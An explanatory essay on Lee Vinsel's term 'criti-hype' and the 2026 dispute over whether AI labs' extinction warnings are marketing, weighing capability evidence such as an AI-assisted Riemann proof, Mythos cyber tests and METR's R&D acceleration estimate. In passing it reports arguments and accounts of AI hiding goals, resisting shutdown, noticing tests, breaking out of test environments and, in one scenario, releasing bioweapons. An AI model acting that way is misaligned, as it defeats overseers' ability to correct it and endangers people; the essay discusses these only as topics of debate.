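# Objections to Lee Vinsel's concept of criti-hype, and the replies

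## What Vinsel meant by criti-hype, and how the word came to be used of AI warnings

Criti-hype is criticism that accepts the exaggerated claims of a technology's promoters. The critic agrees with them that the technology will soon transform society, and disagrees only about whether the change is good. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word in February 2021, mainly with academics, journalists and film-makers in mind. By 2026 it had become a common reply to researchers and executives at AI companies who warn that systems like their own could kill all or nearly all of humanity.

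Some writers object to calling AI warnings criti-hype. They argue that a warning can profit the person who gives it and still be true, that some claims about AI which sceptics called hype have since come true, and that the word makes it easy to dismiss real dangers. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about the word itself, which Vinsel defined more narrowly than many people who now use it do.

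### The essay of February 2021

Vinsel teaches at Virginia Tech in the department of science, technology and society, a field that studies how people make technologies and live with them. He published "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" on the website Medium on 1 February 2021. Hype here means claims about what a technology can or will do that go beyond the evidence and attract attention or money. The people who spread it, such as founders, investors and publicists, are called boosters. Vinsel's named example is Elon Musk.

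Vinsel complains that much critical writing depends on these claims. Doug Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes at length a passage in which Vinsel describes critics who "retain the picture of extraordinary change" but replace the benefits with dangers, as if they took startups' press releases and covered them "with hellscapes". Vinsel calls the result criti-hype, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

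Boosters of a technology predict how much it will change things and say the change will be good. The critics Vinsel has in mind dispute that the change will be good but accept the prediction of how large it will be. Because both sides agree on that prediction, someone who listens to them may well become more confident in it, although neither side has tested it.

Vinsel's best-known example is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School, argues that companies such as Google and Facebook collect records of what people do, sell predictions made from them, and increasingly steer behaviour to make the predictions come true. The documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), in which Zuboff appears, presented a similar argument to a mass audience. Vinsel objects that these companies advertise the power to steer behaviour to their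 customers, and that Zuboff and the film-makers accepted the advertising as fact.

He tests the pitch against an experiment that critics of Facebook often cite, which Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published in 2014. They altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012, holding back some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another, and then counted the emotional words those users wrote. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly fewer positive words. It alarmed people that Facebook had changed its users' mood without telling them.

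The change was very small. The largest effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. By the usual rule of thumb a d of 0.2 is small, and this was a tenth of that. If the word counts follow a bell curve, the two groups overlap by about 99 percent. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one whose feed Facebook had left alone would be the more positive about 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Users whose feeds had been altered wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The researchers could be confident that such a small difference was real because their sample included nearly 700,000 people.

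Kramer and his colleagues argued in the paper that on a platform of Facebook's size, even tiny effects add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point, and one week of word counts also reveals little about the effects of years of use, so the experiment doesn't rule out that social media does harm. But Vinsel objects to treating the study as proof that Facebook can control how people feel, and the tiny effects strongly support his objection.

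Vinsel attributes criti-hype among academics largely to money. The leaders of the Human Genome Project in the United States set aside 3 percent of its budget, and later 5 percent, for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, a field that became known as ELSI. Scholars who are paid from a technology's budget to study its dangers have little reason to conclude that nothing much will come of it soon. Vinsel sees the same pattern in nanotechnology, where Arizona State University became a centre for publicly funded research into the social effects of a revolution that promoters had announced in advance.

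This establishes an incentive, but not that any given study was wrong, and Vinsel writes that "many (though certainly not all)" of these researchers repeated or increased the hype. Some of the early ELSI work dealt with employers and insurers who might misuse genetic test results, a problem Congress considered serious enough to legislate against in 2008.

Vinsel borrows the phrase "wishful worries" from David C. Brock, a historian of computing, to describe the kind of danger he distrusts. Brock uses it for problems it would be nice to have, which he contrasts with the "actual agonies" of the present. For example, worrying about a machine that reads minds assumes that the machine works.

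Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, gives the example of software that purports to read people's emotions from their faces. Many scientists think this is impossible because people do not express emotions in a uniform way. US Senator Jeff Merkley had worried that governments could use such software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma points out that this worry might lead to a ban only at protests. Employers could then keep using the software to judge job applicants, and its makers could cite a senator who believed that it worked. In the European Union, by contrast, campaigners attacked the science behind emotion recognition, and the final AI Act bans it in workplaces and schools, though with exemptions for criminal investigation.

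Vinsel limits the charge in ways that people who use the word seldom mention. He accepts that technology carries risks, and that for every risk somebody overstated there were others that people underestimated. He is criticizing scenarios that are not even realistic projections from what a technology does now. His definition does not cover a critic who examines a system, finds that it works and concludes that it is dangerous. The essay is less helpful when a technology's abilities are changing quickly and people disagree about which projections are realistic. Vinsel did not expect AI to be such a case in 2021, when he forecast another AI winter (a slump in funding and interest).

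### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a warning criti-hype may mean that it is overstated, that the speaker gains money, attention or standing from it, or that the speaker does not believe it. They may also mean that the warning, whatever the motive behind it, helps to sell the technology by making it look more powerful than it is.

Whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is accurate, since a sincere person can exaggerate and a cynic can happen to be right. A researcher can also gain from a warning that only damages the industry.

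Vinsel's definition covers criticism that both "feeds on" hype, by repeating other people's exaggerated picture of a technology, and "feeds" it, by spreading that picture with new force. The definition doesn't depend on what the critic earns or believes. Vinsel can count Zuboff's book as criti-hype even though she had no advertising to sell, and without doubting that Facebook horrified her. Rob Horning reads the term this way in *The postman always rings twice*, a discussion of the media critic Neil Postman, and writes that such critics boost technology "inadvertently".

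The essay's tone is harsher than its definition of criti-hype. Vinsel calls the grant-funded researchers "professional concern trolls of technoculture", meaning people who feign worry, and jokes that "hype-o-crit" would often be more accurate. Readers who took criti-hype to mean a dishonest or paid warning therefore had some basis for it in the essay.

Overstatement is the most important part of the concept. Hype by definition goes beyond the evidence, so an accurate warning cannot be criti-hype, even if the speaker and the company that built the system profit from it. Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype therefore has to show from evidence about the technology that the warning is overstated, as Vinsel did with the Facebook experiment. The speaker's salary can't show this, though it may be a good reason to check the warning.

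The effect is harder to show, and the people who allege it mostly rely on its plausibility. Sharma argues that warnings like Merkley's would reinforce the vendors' claims and speed up the spread of their products. This is believable, but Sharma does not measure whether any vendor sold more as a result. A frightening account of a product might attract some investors, but it might also repel others or prompt a regulator to step in.

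### From outside critics to company insiders

Other writers took up the word at once, and some applied it to new targets. On 2 February 2021, a day after the essay appeared, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow (2021) used it in *Criti-Hype* to describe technologists who confess to being evil geniuses. In April 2022, Doctorow's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* applied it to Barack Obama. Belshaw, who works in education, recognised criti-hype in years of argument over online courses, digital badges and cryptocurrency.

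The essay also had admirers inside the AI industry. On 15 February 2023 Yann LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, recommended it as an "excellent paper" about work that magnifies "the imagined dangers of a new technology". His summary is close to the original and keeps the point that such work feeds on the advocates' hype. But LeCun's laboratory was building the technology, and for him the word was a defence against alarm about his own field, whereas Vinsel had meant it as a rebuke to critics who were too credulous about companies like Meta.

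Five weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* dismissed the letter's central claim as nonsense, described ChatGPT as a text generator with no idea what it is doing, and located the real dangers of AI in surveillance, data theft and the extraction of labour and resources. It applied Vinsel's word to the way newspapers and broadcasters then repeated the letter's claims without examining them.

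That was still close to the 2021 meaning, with credulous journalists as the parasites, but the list of signatories complicated it. More than 27,000 people had signed the warning by the time the *Umbau* critic wrote, including researchers at Cambridge and Harvard who had no product to sell, people from the industry, and Elon Musk, whom Vinsel had used as his example of a booster. Vinsel's essay had treated the person who exaggerates and the critic who borrows the exaggeration as separate people, but now one person could be both.

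Vinsel played a smaller part in this shift than it may seem. Vice interviewed him for its technology podcast, *Cyber*, and introduced the episode with jokes about an artificial general intelligence (an AI as capable as people at nearly everything) launching the world's nuclear weapons or turning everyone into paperclips. In the introduction, the producers define criti-hype in their own words as "a kind of techno doomerism" and remark that people talk of ruin "when they're selling something". They attribute neither line to Vinsel, and the second adds a sales motive that was not in his definition.

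On his podcast, *Peoples & Things*, Vinsel has treated AI mostly as a matter of money and inflated promises. He talked with the linguist Emily Bender about what is driving the AI bubble (New Books Network, *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype*), and with the technology consultant Jeffrey Funk about whether generative AI is the latest in a run of investment bubbles (New Books Network, *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles*). According to a summary in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, when he returned to the failings of critics in 2024, he was still addressing academics, who he thinks study fashionable new technologies and neglect the ones that already hurt people.

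Horning observes that after OpenAI's rise other writers began to apply the word to fears that a general intelligence might go rogue. By the autumn of 2026, suspicion fell increasingly on the companies' own staff. Richard Seymour made the case against them that September in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and a day later Leigh Phillips took the other side in the same magazine, in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). The summary above Phillips's article gives the meaning that the word had by then acquired on the American left: "an exaggeration of AI's power that benefits Big Tech". This definition still involves overstatement, but it mentions who benefits instead of the critic who believed someone else's publicity.

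Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, went further that October, defining criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Jones gives as examples Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears of human extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. Unlike Vinsel's definition, this one makes the critics members of the industry and says that their purpose is to promote it. The critics Vinsel described had repeated other people's exaggerations, but a researcher at Anthropic may be drawing on his or her own experiments, so tracing a warning back to a booster's claims is no longer enough to dismiss it. Jones does address the question central to Vinsel's definition, arguing that neither man has evidence for what he predicts. Jones needs facts about AI to support that argument, and would need the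 same facts if Coxon and Hubinger had never worked for an AI company.

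## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe are a sales pitch

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in a post on X that had more than 110 million views by the next day. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt."

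Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI's behaviour match what its makers intend), stayed at the company but agreed with him in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years is above 10 percent. Hubinger added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

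Many people still took this for marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people commonly read Hubinger's post as a terrible blunder or a calculated attempt to frighten people.

### How a sincere warning could still sell AI

Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin a week later, accepts that both men believe what they say and asks what purpose the belief serves. He argues that "the risk is the justification" for building a machine that its makers think has a one in ten chance of killing everybody: if conscientious people don't build it, with proper constraints, worse people will. The greater the danger, the more important it becomes that the conscientious company builds it first, and the more money the company can ask for.

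Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reasons in much this way. Days after the resignation, he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In the same essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and warns that not building it might leave it to authoritarian powers. Seymour has described the argument accurately, but that argument rests on the premise that the technology is dangerous.

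Seymour attacks that premise too. The usual case for catastrophe, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, begins with an AI that picks up an unintended goal in training. The AI then has reason to hide the goal, avoid being switched off and gather resources, since these help with almost any goal. Seymour replies that a language model is a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it, and has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may speak of its "goals" to help them predict what it will do, but he thinks they then slip into treating the goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

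The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this way of predicting things the intentional stance. His example was a chess computer, whose moves are easiest to predict if you suppose that it wants to win. The computer can beat you whether or not it really wants anything. An AI that only behaves as if it had goals could be dangerous in the same way, so Seymour's point about inner goals doesn't rule out the risk. His doubt about how widely the stance applies is better founded. It may work well for the systems that researchers have tested and fail for a superintelligence, which nobody has tested.

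Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the people AI safety researchers associate with. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) responds to the September warnings with a reading list and passages from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*. The book calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". It argues that both believe AI is inevitable and will be powerful, autonomous and, if we handle it well, beneficial.

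This fits Amodei fairly well. It doesn't fit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody should build superintelligence and that governments can stop it. Emily Bender had already drawn complaints about this grouping in March 2024, when she attributed an open letter signed by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the "AI Safety" crowd. A number of people in AI safety told her that they had nothing to do with it. In *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024), she replied that the two camps sound nearly the same and that some people had signed both this letter and the earlier one calling for a pause. She then criticized a magazine article about a report, commissioned by the US government, that warned of an "extinction-level threat". The report recommended that Congress outlaw training above a certain amount of computing power. It may well have exaggerated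 the danger, but such a law would badly hurt the companies whose pitch the report was supposedly repeating.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, says in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of AI catastrophe can serve as advertising, "intentional or not", even if they are sincere and the risks are real. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and only an enormously powerful technology could justify them. A machine that could end civilisation would be powerful enough, and presumably it could also do routine office work.

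In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), Noah Smith, who writes about economics, finds it hard to believe that warnings of AI catastrophe are a sales pitch. He imagines a company selling a microwave that cooks perfectly and also paralyses the family that buys it. The journalist Brian Merchant had offered an answer in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. He argued that putting off customers is no problem when "what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

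Merchant's answer is more plausible for investors than for ordinary customers. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. The companies seem to prefer reassurance in their advertisements. Fear might still persuade people deciding whether to invest billions in a company, but Serazio gives no evidence that it did.

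Cory Doctorow argues that AI companies promise investors something different, a share of the wages that employers will save by replacing their workers. He made this argument in a speech at the University of Washington, published in December 2025, which Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* discusses. He thinks a salesman can persuade a boss that AI can do the workers' jobs, even though it can't. Talk of extinction might make the salesman's claims more impressive, but the pitch works without it.

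Other sceptics are more concerned with the words that people use. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) reports that conferences on AI risk are "not full of cynics and frauds", but he worries about the vocabulary he hears there. If engineers call a system's unwanted behaviour a failure, people trust the system less, whereas a system described as a scheming machine still sounds powerful, and somebody may put it in charge of work it can't do. AI safety researchers could act on this useful warning without changing their beliefs about the danger.

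In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and asks them to stop. He wants them to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits, justify the costs and promise not to destroy anything. That would be good advice if there were no danger. Newport is confident there isn't, because he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, as he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

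### What the people who warn say in reply

Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin, agrees that the suspicion is reasonable, since the public has lived through the hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse and has heard many predictions of doom. But as in the story of the boy who cried wolf, false alarms don't rule out a real danger, and they can lead people to ignore it when it comes. Phillips concludes that the plausibility of criti-hype "should not substitute for examining evidence".

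One of the false alarms on Phillips's list shows how such an examination can go. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would make a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, had an obvious interest in calling it safe, but its physicists also gave a reason that outsiders could check without trusting CERN. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

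Phillips also points to the summer's reports that AI agents had broken out of test environments, and to people who warn about AI but have no stake in it. Some of these people are warning of a different danger, though. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, is worried about the systems that banks depend on. His warning is good evidence that AI poses serious dangers, which is all Phillips uses it to show, but it doesn't support Hubinger's 10 percent.

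Yudkowsky and Soares answer the marketing charge on their book's website, under the heading *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They agree that chief executives deserve cynicism. They say we can learn "a little" about how far to trust these executives by asking whether fear raises money, but almost nothing about how a superintelligence would behave, because a danger may be real or unreal whether or not warning of it is profitable. They add that they were warning of this danger before the companies existed. They told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against his push to make AI systems ever larger.

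David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the worry is decades older than the companies. He is right about its age. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. A company could still make use of an old fear, and Krueger acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

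Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, defends the expectation that AI will keep improving quickly. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues that every generation of GPT models has been better than the last. He expects this to level off some day, but says nobody has given a compelling reason why it should happen just short of human ability. On this argument, the record supports expecting further improvement, and anyone who expects AI to stop here needs a special argument.

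That is a good defence of expecting more capable AI, but it doesn't by itself show that such AI would cause human extinction. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) replies by quoting the end of one *AI 2027* scenario, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. A reader could accept everything Alexander says about GPT models and still think this scenario very unlikely. Extinction would also depend on what the AI tried to do, whether anyone could stop it, and how much harm it could do in the physical world.

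People who use the charge have also answered the claim of independence. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* points out that the technology investor Peter Thiel gave important early backing to Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky does have something to gain from alarm, since he has a book to sell and an institute that warns of extinction will tend to attract donors who fear it. It is harder to see how a technology investor would profit from a campaign to shut down the industry.

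Jones objects that Coxon offered no evidence and hardly any detail about how the disaster would happen, and that journalists repeated round numbers without asking for either. Bender and Hanna also call the evidence for such scenarios thin or nonexistent. These objections address the content of the warnings, as Phillips, Yudkowsky and Soares had asked critics to do.

### How much an interested warning is worth

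A company's commercial motive for issuing warnings can make them weak evidence of danger without making them evidence that the company is harmless. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 companies are building something dangerous. Warnings are good for business, so 90 of the dangerous companies issue one, and so do 720 of the 900 harmless ones. If all you know about a company is that it issued a warning, the chance that it is dangerous is 90 out of 810, or about 11 percent, up from 10 percent before you heard the warning.

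Now suppose an outside expert with nothing to gain looks at each company. The expert issues warnings for 60 of the dangerous companies and, by mistake, for 90 of the harmless ones. The chance that a company is dangerous, given a warning from this expert, is 60 out of 150, or 40 percent.

A company's warning should make people less worried only if dangerous companies are less likely than harmless ones to give it. Firms have often hidden real dangers, as tobacco companies did with cancer, because admitting them invites lawsuits and bans. An imaginary danger is safer to talk about. If only 50 of the 100 dangerous companies gave a warning, while 720 of the harmless ones still did, a warning would lower the chance that a company is dangerous from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent. Anyone who takes comfort in AI companies' warnings would need to show that these companies speak more freely about dangers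 they don't believe in.

Coxon falls somewhere between the company and the outside expert. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told the reporter that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns OpenAI shares, which might rise if people came to think AI was more powerful, but he had just told a very large audience that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly.

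His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right. Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. He can report firsthand that his colleagues are frightened and that models now often detect when someone is testing them, but he has no inside knowledge of what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has built one.

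Better-placed outsiders share his fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI and left Google in 2023, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the Turing Award with him, has also warned of extinction. They know the technology and aren't selling it, so their alarm deserves more weight than a company's. But the two are old colleagues, and many people in AI safety have read the same books and go to the same conferences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

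### What Anthropic did

People who believe in a danger will usually give something up to reduce it, so a company's conduct can help show whether it believes its own warnings. Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 as evidence.

On 19 November, about ten weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. It was the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The warnings hadn't scared investors away, but the sale doesn't show whether they had attracted any. Investors also had the company's products and sales to go by, and nobody can know how the offering would have gone without Coxon's post.

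Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

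Several people who share Dario Amodei's fears were unimpressed by Anthropic's training delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want a pause in AI research as soon as possible and a deal with China. They estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors haven't stopped.

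The forecasters estimated how much time the world gains, which may be very different from what Anthropic gives up, so their number doesn't show that the delay was merely a gesture. A company could lose six weeks of sales from a new model and gain the world only two days. The pause on releases may cost Anthropic more, since it can't earn anything from a model it hasn't released.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the 14-day wait into the AI Futures Project's model and finds that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing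 to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. These critics are unlikely to have been helping to sell Anthropic, since they argue that its promise would achieve little.

One would expect a small delay from a company that only wanted to look responsible, but a frightened company might also delay only briefly if it thought its rivals would carry on without it. The stock market's reaction doesn't distinguish between the two. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but if investors do reward caution, a company could afford a small delay even if it believed none of its own warnings.

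If extinction talk reliably sold AI, one would also expect executives to use more of it as they had more to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that Altman did the reverse. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2023, with ChatGPT on the market, he told Congress that his concerns included privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, but he left out extinction. Two weeks later, however, he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman seems to adjust his message to his audience, so both his warnings and his omission of extinction before Congress are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

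## What follows when capability claims come true

What happened after people made a claim about AI is better evidence of whether it was hype than their motives are. Calling a claim hype is also a kind of forecast, because if the claim comes true a few years later, the promoter judged the technology better than the critic did. People who object to the word criti-hype think this has happened several times with AI, and that critics should check their record before using the word again.

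A sceptic can reply that a claim may have little evidence behind it and still come true. Somebody who picks the winning lottery numbers was still guessing. This reply is a good defence for wrongly dismissing one claim, but if the claims a sceptic dismisses keep coming true, the sceptic is probably overlooking evidence that other people have.

Judging who was right also requires a definite claim to check. In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, the mathematician Bachman (2026) complains that calls to resist AI hype are now much more common in academic circles than the hype itself. Bachman suggests asking which claim the critic means, who made it, and who is supposed to believe it.

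### Vinsel's remarks on AI in 2021

Vinsel's essay makes several claims about AI that can now be checked. He criticized the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, for repeating McKinsey's estimate that 60 percent of occupations could have a third of their activities automated. He wrote that "the wind appears to be going out of the sales of 'AI'" and that the claims about productivity and unemployment appeared to be bunk.

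The remark about sales has proved the least accurate. OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty-two months later, and Anthropic's record share sale followed in 2026. Investors can be wrong, but the technology also improved. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

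McKinsey's figure is harder to judge because it was an estimate of what companies could automate by adapting existing technology, not a forecast of unemployment. McKinsey made the estimate in 2017 and expected the change to take decades. Vinsel had good reason to object to critics who repeated a consultancy's estimate without testing it. But the figure no longer looks far-fetched as a rough guide to what machines might do. In early 2025, Anthropic analysed conversations with Claude and found that in about 36 percent of occupations, people were using the model for at least a quarter of the tasks. Asking a model for help with a task is not the same as automating it, but models have improved a lot since then.

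"Bunk" was too strong a word for the claims about productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent. That is a real gain in one kind of job, but the study didn't measure how much AI has added to the output of a whole economy.

Vinsel's essay has held up much better on unemployment. The American rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). It was above 6 percent when he wrote the essay during the pandemic. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million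 people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the earlier trend.

These numbers could miss a good deal. Companies decide for themselves what to blame for a layoff, and some may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are poor. A firm that stops hiring graduates because AI can do their work has no layoffs to report, and American hiring had stalled by November. But Jones is right that the mass unemployment people warned of has not arrived. In the best-known version of his warning, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within one to five years. That period has not ended, but eighteen months later there was little sign of it in the unemployment rate.

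### A proof and a hacking model

In 2021, a company that promised to settle the Riemann hypothesis with AI within six years would have sounded like a booster. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

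The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. People don't have to read all those lines, but they do have to confirm that the last one states the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. Lean's users did this within a day and certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic had gone public the day before the release, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

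The proof settles an argument about what AI guided by a skilled person can do in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about work where a program can't check the answer.

Anthropic's claims about hacking were harder for outsiders to check. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so dangerous that it shared the model only with selected organisations, to help them secure their software. A sceptic quoted in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* objected that nobody else could evaluate the model, and suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin replied to people who thought his video on the model had been alarmist. He was 50/50 on whether they were right.

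Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The reviewers distinguished finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. They combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit-writing, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equally good from tests of an early version of Mythos.

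The evidence on finding weaknesses was more ambiguous. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 262 percent above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already searched with several other AI tools.

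Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities were not just "hype". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, based on separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, also reported a step up, though AI models were already improving rapidly at cyber tasks. Sceptics had a fair complaint in April, when outsiders could check very little of what Anthropic claimed. By June outsiders could check more, and the claim had held up well on exploits but less clearly on finding flaws, so a single verdict of "hype" or "not hype" would have been partly wrong.

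### AI that helps to build AI

Hubinger's fear of extinction depends partly on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. Jones wrote on 8 October 2026: "Evidence of RSI? There is none."

Some evidence was already public. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing non-profit METR, argued that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

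Four weeks after Jones's article, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

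METR's main measure was an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR compared | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
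| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and that guess is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

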